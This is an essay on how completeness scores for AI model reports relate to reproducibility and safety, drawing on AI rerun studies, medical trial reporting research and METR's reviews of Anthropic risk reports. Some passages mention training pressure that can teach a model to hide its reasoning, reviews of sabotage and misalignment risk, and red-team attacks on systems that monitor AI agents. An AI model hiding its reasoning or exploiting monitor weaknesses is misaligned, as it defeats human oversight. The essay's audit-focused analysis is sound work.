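Readers may conclude from a completeness score of 0.95 that other people could reproduce the work, that the researchers did it well or that the model is safe. They may also take a score of 0.30 to mean that the work was careless. Much of the evidence on whether these conclusions are right comes from outside frontier AI reports. Some researchers have tried to rerun published AI experiments, and others have compared papers on medical trials with the trials' plans.

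### Rerunning influential AI papers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce some of the most cited AI papers. They took ten empirical papers each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight that required new data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without contacting the authors, because they thought the documentation should be enough. They counted an experiment as reproduced if rerunning it gave the same output or led to the same conclusion.

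| Material available | Papers | All finished experiments reproduced | Some reproduced | None reproduced | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

They therefore reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers with code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 with data alone (33%). This supports putting a lot of weight on shared code, although the numbers are small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 49% to 97% for papers with code and data and 15% to 58% for those with data alone. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time.

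"All finished experiments" is also a generous standard. The team finished about 19 of the 55 experiments in the five papers in that cell of the table, including one of ten for one paper. Their detailed results label another of the five a failure, even though every experiment they finished for it agreed with the original. Counting it as a success fits their definition, but counting it as a failure would lower the 86% to 71%.

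Some missing details hurt reproducibility much more than others. The team reproduced none of the five studies in which the dataset named in the paper didn't match the version online, and none of the four in which the authors hadn't explained how they divided their data into training and test sets. They did reproduce about four of the six papers that omitted parameter settings, and all four in which they noted missing random seeds.

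Gundersen and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the code's documentation doesn't matter much as long as the authors share the code. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they reproduced nearly all the papers that came with code, so almost any flaw in the code would have looked harmless in this sample.

Still, the differences between items are a problem for a score that weights them equally. A paper that omits its seed and parameter settings loses two items, as does one that omits its data split and dataset version, but on this evidence the second paper is much harder to reproduce. A paper can also get a respectable score while lacking a few items essential to reproducing it, which is how the papers studied by Da Ros and colleagues could average 0.62 when only 1.79% came with enough material for a full attempt.

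Authors can also satisfy an item without serving its purpose. In two of the 22 studies, they had shared their code only as compiled programs, which people can't easily read. A rater might well answer "yes" to "Is the code available?" The team couldn't reproduce either study, and they describe such research as posing as open.

### When the code runs but the result is different

Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, 2025) studied systems that suggest products or songs by guessing what a user is trying to do. They found 13 recent papers on these systems in leading journals and conferences, and wrote to authors who hadn't shared their material. They got the code running for five of the papers (38%), almost the same rate as in a similar 2019 study.

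They then ran each system on the original data and compared it with simple older methods, which they tuned carefully. The table gives one recall result per system. Recall is the share of the items a user chose that appear among the system's top suggestions.

| System and dataset | Recall in the paper | Recall from the supplied code | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCF, Gowalla | 0.179 | 0.133 | 0.183 |
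| KGIN, Amazon Book | 0.168 | 0.143 | 0.166 |
| IDS4NR, Amazon Music | 0.136 | 0.106 | 0.219 |
| DCCF, Gowalla | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.245 |
| BIGCF, Gowalla | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.245 |

For DGCF, most of the shortfall came from a few missing settings. The authors supplied one set for all their datasets. With settings that other researchers had found, including a larger batch size (the number of examples processed at once), the same code reached roughly the published result. Although the paper had runnable code and the exact data, someone following its instructions would have concluded that the result was wrong.

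DCCF and BIGCF are harder to reconcile with the view that reproducibility is a sign of quality. Their code gave almost exactly the published figures, which is a much harder test to pass than a checklist. Yet simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already likes, did better on every dataset. DCCF compared its system with 12 others but fixed an important setting for those systems at a low value instead of tuning it. BIGCF largely copied this setup, so rerunning either paper's experiments reproduces an unfair comparison.

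None of the five papers came with code for the comparison systems or for the tuning. A checklist item on tuning the comparison systems might therefore have pointed to the problem, but one on source code would not have. Five papers from one narrow area aren't enough to estimate a failure rate for machine learning as a whole, and Shehzad and colleagues mention other studies in which complex systems did beat well-tuned simple ones.

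Reruns also fail for more mundane reasons. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes typical problems with the code and data that social scientists share. Scripts may have to run in an undocumented order, or may need a file from a folder that exists only on the author's computer. Some display a figure on the screen but never save it. A rater who checks only that the files are there will miss these problems.

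*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines code released by the social network X, points out that outsiders can't confirm that the company runs the code it published. The system's behaviour also depends on inputs and operating conditions that aren't in the code. Similarly, readers of a model report usually have to trust that the company tested the version it describes.

### Well-reported trials

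Medical researchers have directly studied whether well-reported studies also tend to have good methods. Since 1996, a standard called CONSORT has set out what reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment, should contain. STREAM does much the same for biological tests of AI models.

*Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (2002) scored 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials on a 25-item scale based on CONSORT, then compared the scores with three protections against bias. The first is allocation concealment, which means that the person enrolling patients can't find out which treatment the next one will get. The second is blinding, which means that patients or staff don't know who received the placebo. The third is intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count all patients in the group they were randomly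 assigned to, even if they stopped the treatment.

| Protection | 23 trials with low reporting scores | 18 trials with high reporting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate allocation concealment | At most 1 (4%) | 8 (44%) |
| Adequate blinding | 16 (70%) | 16 (89%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 9 (39%) | 13 (72%) |

The trials with high scores did better on all three, so the score was somewhat informative. But the researchers judged the methods from the same reports that they scored for completeness. If a report didn't mention concealment, they had to rate concealment as unclear, and this alone would produce some of the relationship.

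The difference in reporting scores almost disappears when the comparison covers only trials whose method of analysis is known. The median score was 15.0 for the 33 trials that used intention-to-treat analysis and 14.5 for the 14 that analysed patients by the treatment they received. The other 13 trials are in neither group, presumably because their reports were unclear. These figures suggest that including unclear reports has a large effect on the comparison.

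A high score was also a poor predictor of any single trial's methodological quality. Ten of the 18 best-reported trials lacked clearly adequate concealment, and five had no intention-to-treat analysis.

Even with a scale designed to measure quality itself, a reader who trusts only the high-quality studies can reach opposite conclusions depending on the scale. In 1999, researchers used 25 such scales to sort the same 17 trials into high and low quality. The trials compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. With six of the scales, the newer form had a clear advantage in the low-quality trials but hardly any in the high-quality ones. With seven others, the pattern was reversed, and with the remaining 12, the two groups of trials gave similar results.

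One question, whether the people assessing outcomes knew which drug a patient had received, was more useful than the total scores. When they knew, the trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%). This supports checking a few essential items in model reports, such as the elicitation settings, before the overall score.

### Good trials with poor reports

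Readers need a second source to tell whether an unreported step was skipped or only left out of the paper. For *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (2004), Soares, Daniels and colleagues obtained the protocols, the detailed plans written before a trial starts, for 56 cancer trials by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded American network. They compared these with the 58 papers about the trials, and the network's statistical centre checked the data.

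| Feature | In the trials | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate allocation concealment | 100% | 41% |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 83% | 69% |
| Sample size calculated in advance | 76% | 16% |
| Main outcomes clearly defined | 76% | 10% |
| Patients who dropped out | 91% | 91% |

The researchers had usually used good methods even where their papers didn't report them. Allocation concealment is missing from 34 of the papers, but the researchers had concealed the allocation properly in all of those trials. Of the 49 papers that leave out the sample size calculation, about 35 (71%) describe trials for which the researchers had done one.

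Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials does not reflect the actual*, extended the comparison to 429 trials by eight such networks and got the same result. They also looked at whether weaker methods went with larger treatment effects. Poor blinding seemed to exaggerate the effects by 24% when they judged methods from the papers, but they found no such link when they used the protocols. Correcting for bias based on the published papers would therefore have adjusted for an exaggeration that didn't exist.

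These networks are a favourable case because several committees and the National Cancer Institute review each protocol before a trial begins. Soares and colleagues warn that their sample may not be representative. They also cite an earlier study of 63 breast cancer trials, which checked the papers against information from the lead investigators and found that faulty reports did reflect faulty methods.

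So the meaning of a "no" depends on what else is known about the people who did the work. The cancer networks had every test plan reviewed by outsiders, and AI companies have no equivalent. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies usually produce model reports on aggressive commercial schedules and that testers often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. It would be too generous to assume that a company did everything its report leaves out. But if a report merely lacks a confidence interval, the checklist doesn't support an auditor's claim that "the company did not measure uncertainty."

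### Complete reports and safe models

Because STREAM grades the reporting and not the tests, a company could meet the standard with a bad test. For example, it might test whether its model could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure by asking the model 20 questions on the history of virology. It could publish a sample question, the prompts, the number of runs, the confidence interval and the scores of human experts, along with a clear but mistaken explanation of why the quiz is relevant to the threat. The report might get full marks, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about the danger.

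A complete report can also contain alarming results. If a model beats the experts on every test and the company publishes all the details, the report gets a completeness score of 1.00. That score is useful to know, but it isn't a reason for reassurance.

Reuel and colleagues seem to have designed Evaluation Cards with this kind of misreading in mind. They describe their completeness measure as showing "adequacy not rigor", and they give no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings. In one of their examples, the documentation for MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, fills 26 of the 28 fields in their form, or 93%. Yet two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on it for "Llama 3.2". Meta released several sizes of that model, so the organisations may have tested different ones, and a reader can't tell what either score means.

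Companies can also choose which tests to report. If a company runs five tests and publishes the three with the most comforting results, a rater who grades each published test can give full marks to all three. McCaslin and colleagues describe a related problem, in which companies publish results only for models with safeguards already switched on.

In other industries, Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A checklist would have offered little protection against either.

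### How a stated test format helped

Completeness makes it possible to find some mistakes. OpenAI's report on o3 included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots problems with laboratory protocols. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

But OpenAI also stated that the test required the model to pick a single correct answer from several options. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% in that format. They suggest that the easier format may no longer have been able to separate the two models.

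A harder question format can widen the gap between two models' scores. Suppose each question has five statements and a model gets credit only if it judges all five correctly. If its mistakes are independent, a model that is right about 81% of statements will get 0.81⁵ = 35% of the questions, and one that is right about 85% will get 0.85⁵ = 44%. The gap grows from four percentage points on the statements to nine on the questions.

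The format may not explain the whole change, because the o3 report used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. Still, readers who knew the format had a reason to doubt that the models were equal and knew what to try next, which they couldn't have learned from the two scores alone.

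Shared data helped in a similar way with one of the recommendation systems. When Shehzad and colleagues ran KGIN on data from the music site Last.fm, its recall was more than twice as high as in the paper. They checked the training and test data that the authors had supplied and found overlap between the two for 17,290 of the 23,566 users, so the system had been trained on some of the test answers. If the authors had not shared the data, they would have scored lower on a checklist, and probably nobody outside the team would have found the error.

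### Why outsiders need complete reports

Examples like these support the case for completeness. Outsiders can't check a choice they don't know about, so a missing detail can hide a mistake. Even when a report includes the details, outsiders still have to check them. A rater using the STREAM checklist could have given OpenAI credit for stating the format of the virology test without noticing that it was too easy. Someone had to understand the test to see the difference, and had to run both models again to measure it.

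Outsiders can sometimes test the model themselves, and for a public benchmark that may be a better use of their time than studying the company's report. But their results would describe only the public version, and they wouldn't show whether the company had good grounds for releasing it. To judge that, outsiders need to know what the company did and what it concluded.

### Optimising for the checklist

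Once companies know which items count, they will probably write their reports to satisfy them. The easiest way is to add empty sentences, which automated scorers in particular can wrongly credit. If scores rose for this reason, they would stop measuring disclosure just as people began to rely on them.

Precise items are much harder to satisfy with empty statements. "We carefully considered statistical uncertainty" might satisfy a vague item, and nobody could disprove it, but STREAM requires actual figures. A company can lose the points, invent figures, or publish the real ones, which is what the auditor wants. Inventing figures is risky because a former employee or a later test can expose a false number.

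More precise checklist items can stop companies from earning points with empty sentences, but not from changing what they test. An uplift study of novices in a laboratory takes longer to describe than a multiple-choice quiz, and STREAM gives no credit for it. A company that cared only about its score could therefore spend its testing budget on quizzes and earn the points honestly.

An auditor can make such a change visible by listing the tests in each report and comparing them with those in the company's previous one. If a company drops its most realistic experiment in the same year that its score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, readers should see both facts together. It would also help to add a checklist item that requires companies to name every dangerous-capability test they ran, including those whose results they didn't publish. This would be hard to enforce, but a company that left out a test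 would have published a false list.

The opposite risk is that companies avoid disclosing weaknesses because readers will use them as criticism. KGIN shared its data, which allowed others to find its error, while papers whose data remain private may contain the same mistake. Auditors can reduce this risk a little by crediting a report for disclosing a flaw, even when the flaw counts against the test.

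### Whether scoring changes what people do

Reporting standards have coincided with much better reports in medicine. *Methodological reporting of randomized controlled trials in major hepato-gastroenterology journals* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2011) compared 99 trials from 1998 with 107 from 2008, after the 2001 revision of the CONSORT reporting standard. The share of papers that described how researchers generated the random sequence was 5.7 times as high in 2008 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 10.4). The share that described allocation concealment was 4.1 times as high (2.3 to 7.4).

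A lot else changed in those ten years, so we can't credit CONSORT with all of the improvement. Moher, Jones and Lepage (2001) used a stronger design. They compared reports from before and after CONSORT in three journals that adopted it early (the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*) with reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which hadn't formally adopted it. Soares and colleagues cite a before-and-after study that found an association between CONSORT and better reports. Editors who adopt a standard early may already care more about reporting than others do, and using a comparison journal doesn't remove that difference.

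In AI, the evidence that checklists and scoring improve reporting is mixed. The checklists at the main AI conferences had little clear effect on documentation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index had a clearer effect, since companies disclosed new information while they were being scored, but some of them later became less open.

It is harder to tell whether scoring improves the work itself. The cancer networks were already using allocation concealment even though most of their papers didn't mention it, so better reports from them would have reflected only better writing. An AI company might likewise start reporting how many runs it does without doing more.

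For some items, though, an auditor could eventually answer the question from the disclosures. If companies stated how many times they ran each biology test, the auditor could check after two or three years whether the typical number had risen from one to five. The auditor should record the numbers as well as the yes/no scores, because one run and five runs would both earn a "yes".

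## Independent checks of the withheld material

A public auditor who marks an item "withheld with a reason" has only the company's word that the information exists. The company may, for example, have recorded its elicitation settings in detail, or it may have no record of them. A reviewer who reads the internal files under a confidentiality agreement can find out which is true and report it without revealing the settings.

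### From the public list to the company's files

The public audit gives the reviewer a list to work from. In the earlier example, a company reported 18 of 40 checklist items, withheld 12 and left ten absent, so the list starts with the 12 withheld items. A full check has five steps:

1. For each withheld item, the public auditor notes its wording, the test it concerns, the company's reason for secrecy and any public claim that depends on the information.
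2. The company opens the unredacted report to the reviewer, along with the records behind it, such as test logs. It also supplies an index so that the reviewer can choose what to read.
3. The reviewer applies each item to these records, using the same rules as the public raters.
4. The reviewer drafts three answers per item: whether the information exists, whether it supports the public claim, and whether the company had a good reason to withhold it.
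5. The company checks the draft for confidential details, and the reviewer publishes it with a note of anything the company removed.

The scoring rules have to stay the same for withheld material because an internal document can be as vague as a public one. The phrase "an appropriate number of runs" shouldn't earn credit in a private memo if it earns none in a system card.

A company may have a good reason to keep its prompts secret even if they are poor at eliciting the model's capabilities. In that case, the reviewer can withhold the prompts but tell the public that the elicitation was too weak to support the company's claim.

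The internal records may also explain why the ten absent items are missing.

Some of the 18 reported items are worth checking too, in case any of the company's statements are false. If two are false, a reviewer who checks five items at random has a 49% chance of catching at least one, and checking ten raises that chance to 82%. The company shouldn't know in advance which items the reviewer will pick.

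### A useful attestation and an empty one

Suppose a company publishes this claim: "After extensive elicitation, the model scored 41% on the laboratory troubleshooting test, below the experts' 52%. We are withholding the elicitation settings for security reasons." A reviewer might then publish the following attestation (the company, the test and the figures are invented).

> We read the unredacted log of the test and the scripts that produced the published score. The settings exist and cover the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts per question and the computing limit. Two people spent about 30 hours improving the prompts, and the model could search the web but had only one attempt at each question. The log supports the score of 41% and confirms that the company tested the version it released, but it does not support the word "extensive". On similar tests, we have seen several attempts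 per question raise scores by ten points or more, which would bring this model close to the experts. The company has a good reason to withhold the prompts, which contain ways around the model's refusals, but it had none for withholding the number of attempts, which it has agreed to let us publish here. We chose the logs from a complete index, had eight working days and interviewed one tester. We did not run the model. The company paid us a fixed fee in advance. It could redact confidential details but not our conclusions, and it redacted nothing. This statement covers only the version released on March 20.

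A reader learns from this that the score is genuine, that the comparison with the experts is shaky, and how much of the withheld material the reviewer could see.

An empty attestation might read, "We received non-public information about the company's elicitation methods and had productive discussions with its safety team." This would be just as true if the testers had done nothing more than enter each question once. It confirms only that the reviewer received some information, so the company gets no credit for it.

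### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No company seems to have had its withheld checklist items reviewed in this way, but METR has done something similar. According to its own list of publications, METR issued five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In a risk report, a company argues that the danger from its models is low enough to accept. This differs somewhat from a system card, but the redactions raise the same questions.

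For the first review, Anthropic gave METR both the original report and the version it planned to publish. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators judged the redactions on four points:

| Point | What METR judged |
|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much |
| Justification | Whether the published reasons were right |
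| Balance | Whether the company's interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing |
| Materiality | Whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report |

The redactions were fairly small and covered topics such as how Anthropic filters its training data. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that no other passages had changed. METR also agreed with Anthropic's two reasons for the redactions, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity.

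One group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. It concerned how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and neighbouring Claude models. METR recommended a public summary, and Anthropic added that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). METR could confirm that the estimate existed but not that it was accurate.

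METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. Two suit an attestation about elicitation. One is that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally, and the other is that the model has no known abilities that appear only with tools or techniques Anthropic hadn't shared.

A reviewer who had only collected Anthropic's answers, which remain private, would have passed on a mistake in one of them. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is doing. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

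The next report, on Opus 4.6, had five redactions. METR checked the label on each in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had marked four as protecting intellectual property, but one of these contained none and was only commercially sensitive. METR thought the label on the fifth, "public safety reasons", should also have mentioned operational security. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but they suggest that METR read the redacted text closely.

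A check of redactions covers only text that someone wrote and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR didn't review whether those answers belonged in the public report. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems with a test of whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks. No redaction mark would have alerted readers to those problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no marked redactions to comment on, although METR again relied on non-public evidence. An auditor's list of absent items is therefore a useful supplement to the company's own list of redactions.

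The August 2026 report shows why a reviewer should compare the withheld text with the public claim. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

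METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. The same day, it published a longer, heavily redacted assessment with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but noted that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

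Evaluators have listed redactions at other companies too. METR's Lucas Sato said that its published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said these omissions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

### How much assurance a review gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

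AAL-1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organisation. The paper treats it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

A reviewer who reads only the documents a company hands over can't rule out that some are forged or that others are missing, so the reviewer's attestation belongs near the bottom of this scale. It can still be useful if the reviewer states its level. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors publish the conditions under which a finding stops being valid, because a new version of the model can make the finding obsolete within days.

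The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 for how evaluators should work. SecureBio, which helped to write it, applies it to its tests of biological risks as follows:

| Subject | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Disclose which versions of the model it could test, and say so if the access was insufficient |
| Money | Disclose any funding, and never accept payment that depends on the results |
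| Control | Choose its own methods and write its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Let developers identify confidential business information, but not hide unfavourable results |
| Effect | State whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where it can, so that the company can't quote its findings out of context.

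Audit Cards, the template by Staufer and colleagues, would put this kind of background in a standard form. Its six headings cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (how the company chose and paid the auditors), and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

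Existing reports are weakest on access and integrity, the two headings that matter most for an attestation. The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored averaged 0.35 out of 2 on access and 0.15 on integrity. Seven contained minimal information about access and three about integrity, while the rest contained none. The three that covered integrity were all developers' own papers, so every report by an outside evaluator scored zero on it. An attestation can avoid these gaps with two or three sentences like those in the last paragraph of the invented example.

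### What regulators can demand

A regulator can check withheld material without the developer's invitation. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets programs use it) or to its source code.

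California's authorities have weaker powers under SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries about models used internally, and the attorney general can sue over violations. But the act doesn't provide for routine inspection of the unredacted originals that companies have to keep. Officials would probably see them only during an investigation or a lawsuit.

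Confidentiality rules limit what officials in both places can publish. They could still release a short attestation that reveals no secrets.

### How a review can mislead

Companies usually choose their reviewers and often set the terms of review. An auditor who needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids part of this problem because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But it does accept access and free use of models from the companies, which may not offer either again to a harsh reviewer.

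*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It would also help if someone other than the company's managers ordered the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's shareholders, can request one for the risk reports. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

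Control over publication can distort the record even if every reviewer is honest. Anthropic could veto METR's March review. It could also veto the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions to that one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot with four companies, says that any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. The evaluators noted redactions only if they thought them highly relevant to the conclusions about risk.

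Suppose outsiders review ten reports and find serious problems in three. If the companies veto two of those three reviews, the public sees one bad result out of eight instead of three out of ten. Announcing each review when it starts lets people notice if one is never published. Anthropic allowed METR to do this in March, and METR wants companies in future reviews to have the right to redact but not to veto.

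Narrow access is harder for readers to spot. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could check whether the hidden passages were consistent with the public ones, but not whether the internal report matched the underlying data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, even for the eleven-week assessment in the autumn.

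Short deadlines also weaken these checks. In March, METR received a revised version of Anthropic's report one day before submitting its updated review, although it had already spent three weeks on the earlier draft. A reviewer who first received the whole file the evening before release could confirm very little.

### Cost, leaks and scarce reviewers

The autumn assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person, and few developers' reports could get that much attention.

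Checking 12 withheld items is a much smaller job than the assessment, which tried to measure how fast a whole company was progressing. The checklist reviewer mostly has to find particular records and compare them with particular sentences. The company can shorten the work by indexing its test logs as it goes. If time is still short, the reviewer can start with the items that the release decision depends on.

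Every additional reader also increases the risk of a leak, and evaluators are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

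The reviewer can reduce this risk by reading the files on the company's premises and taking no copies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies METR's team with equipment and workspace. This protects the files but may let the company watch what the reviewers look up. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, or having an AI system summarise it. Using an AI summary needs care, since it could contain the kinds of mistakes that automated scorers make.

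The shortage of reviewers may be the most serious practical obstacle. METR wrote all five reviews described above, all about a single company. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme, and joint teams where no single organisation has all the expertise. Checklist work is also easy to divide. A careful generalist can confirm that a log records five runs, which leaves specialists free to judge the elicitation.

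In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She adds that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. This is a strong argument against using attestations for information that a company could safely publish. But a reviewer can verify the number of attempts per question. For judgements such as "the elicitation was good enough", the reviewer should publish as much of the reasoning as possible, so that other experts can disagree with it.

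### Items that require testing the model

Records are enough to check many items, including the number of runs, the experts' scores and the results that would have changed the company's decision. Reviewers can only partly check other items from records.

| Item | What the records can settle | What requires the model |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and attempts that the testers used | Whether better methods would raise the score |
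| Safeguards | Which ones were active | Whether a determined user can get past them |
| Model version | Which version the log names | Whether the released product behaves like it |
| Overlap between training data and tests | Whether the company searched for copies, and what it found | Whether the model does worse on questions it can't have seen |

SecureBio tests for the overlap by keeping some questions entirely private and comparing a model's results on them with its results on questions it has shared more widely. A much higher score on the shared questions would suggest that the model had learned them. SecureBio also asks for versions of models without safety filters so that it can measure their underlying abilities.

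Safeguards need this kind of testing most, because a safeguard can fail even when its description is complete and accurate. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which evaluators attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities both times.

Reviewers can combine the two kinds of evidence. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. If a reviewer's rerun gives a higher score than the company's, the company's elicitation was probably too weak. A lower score is harder to interpret because the reviewer may have had less time or worse tools.
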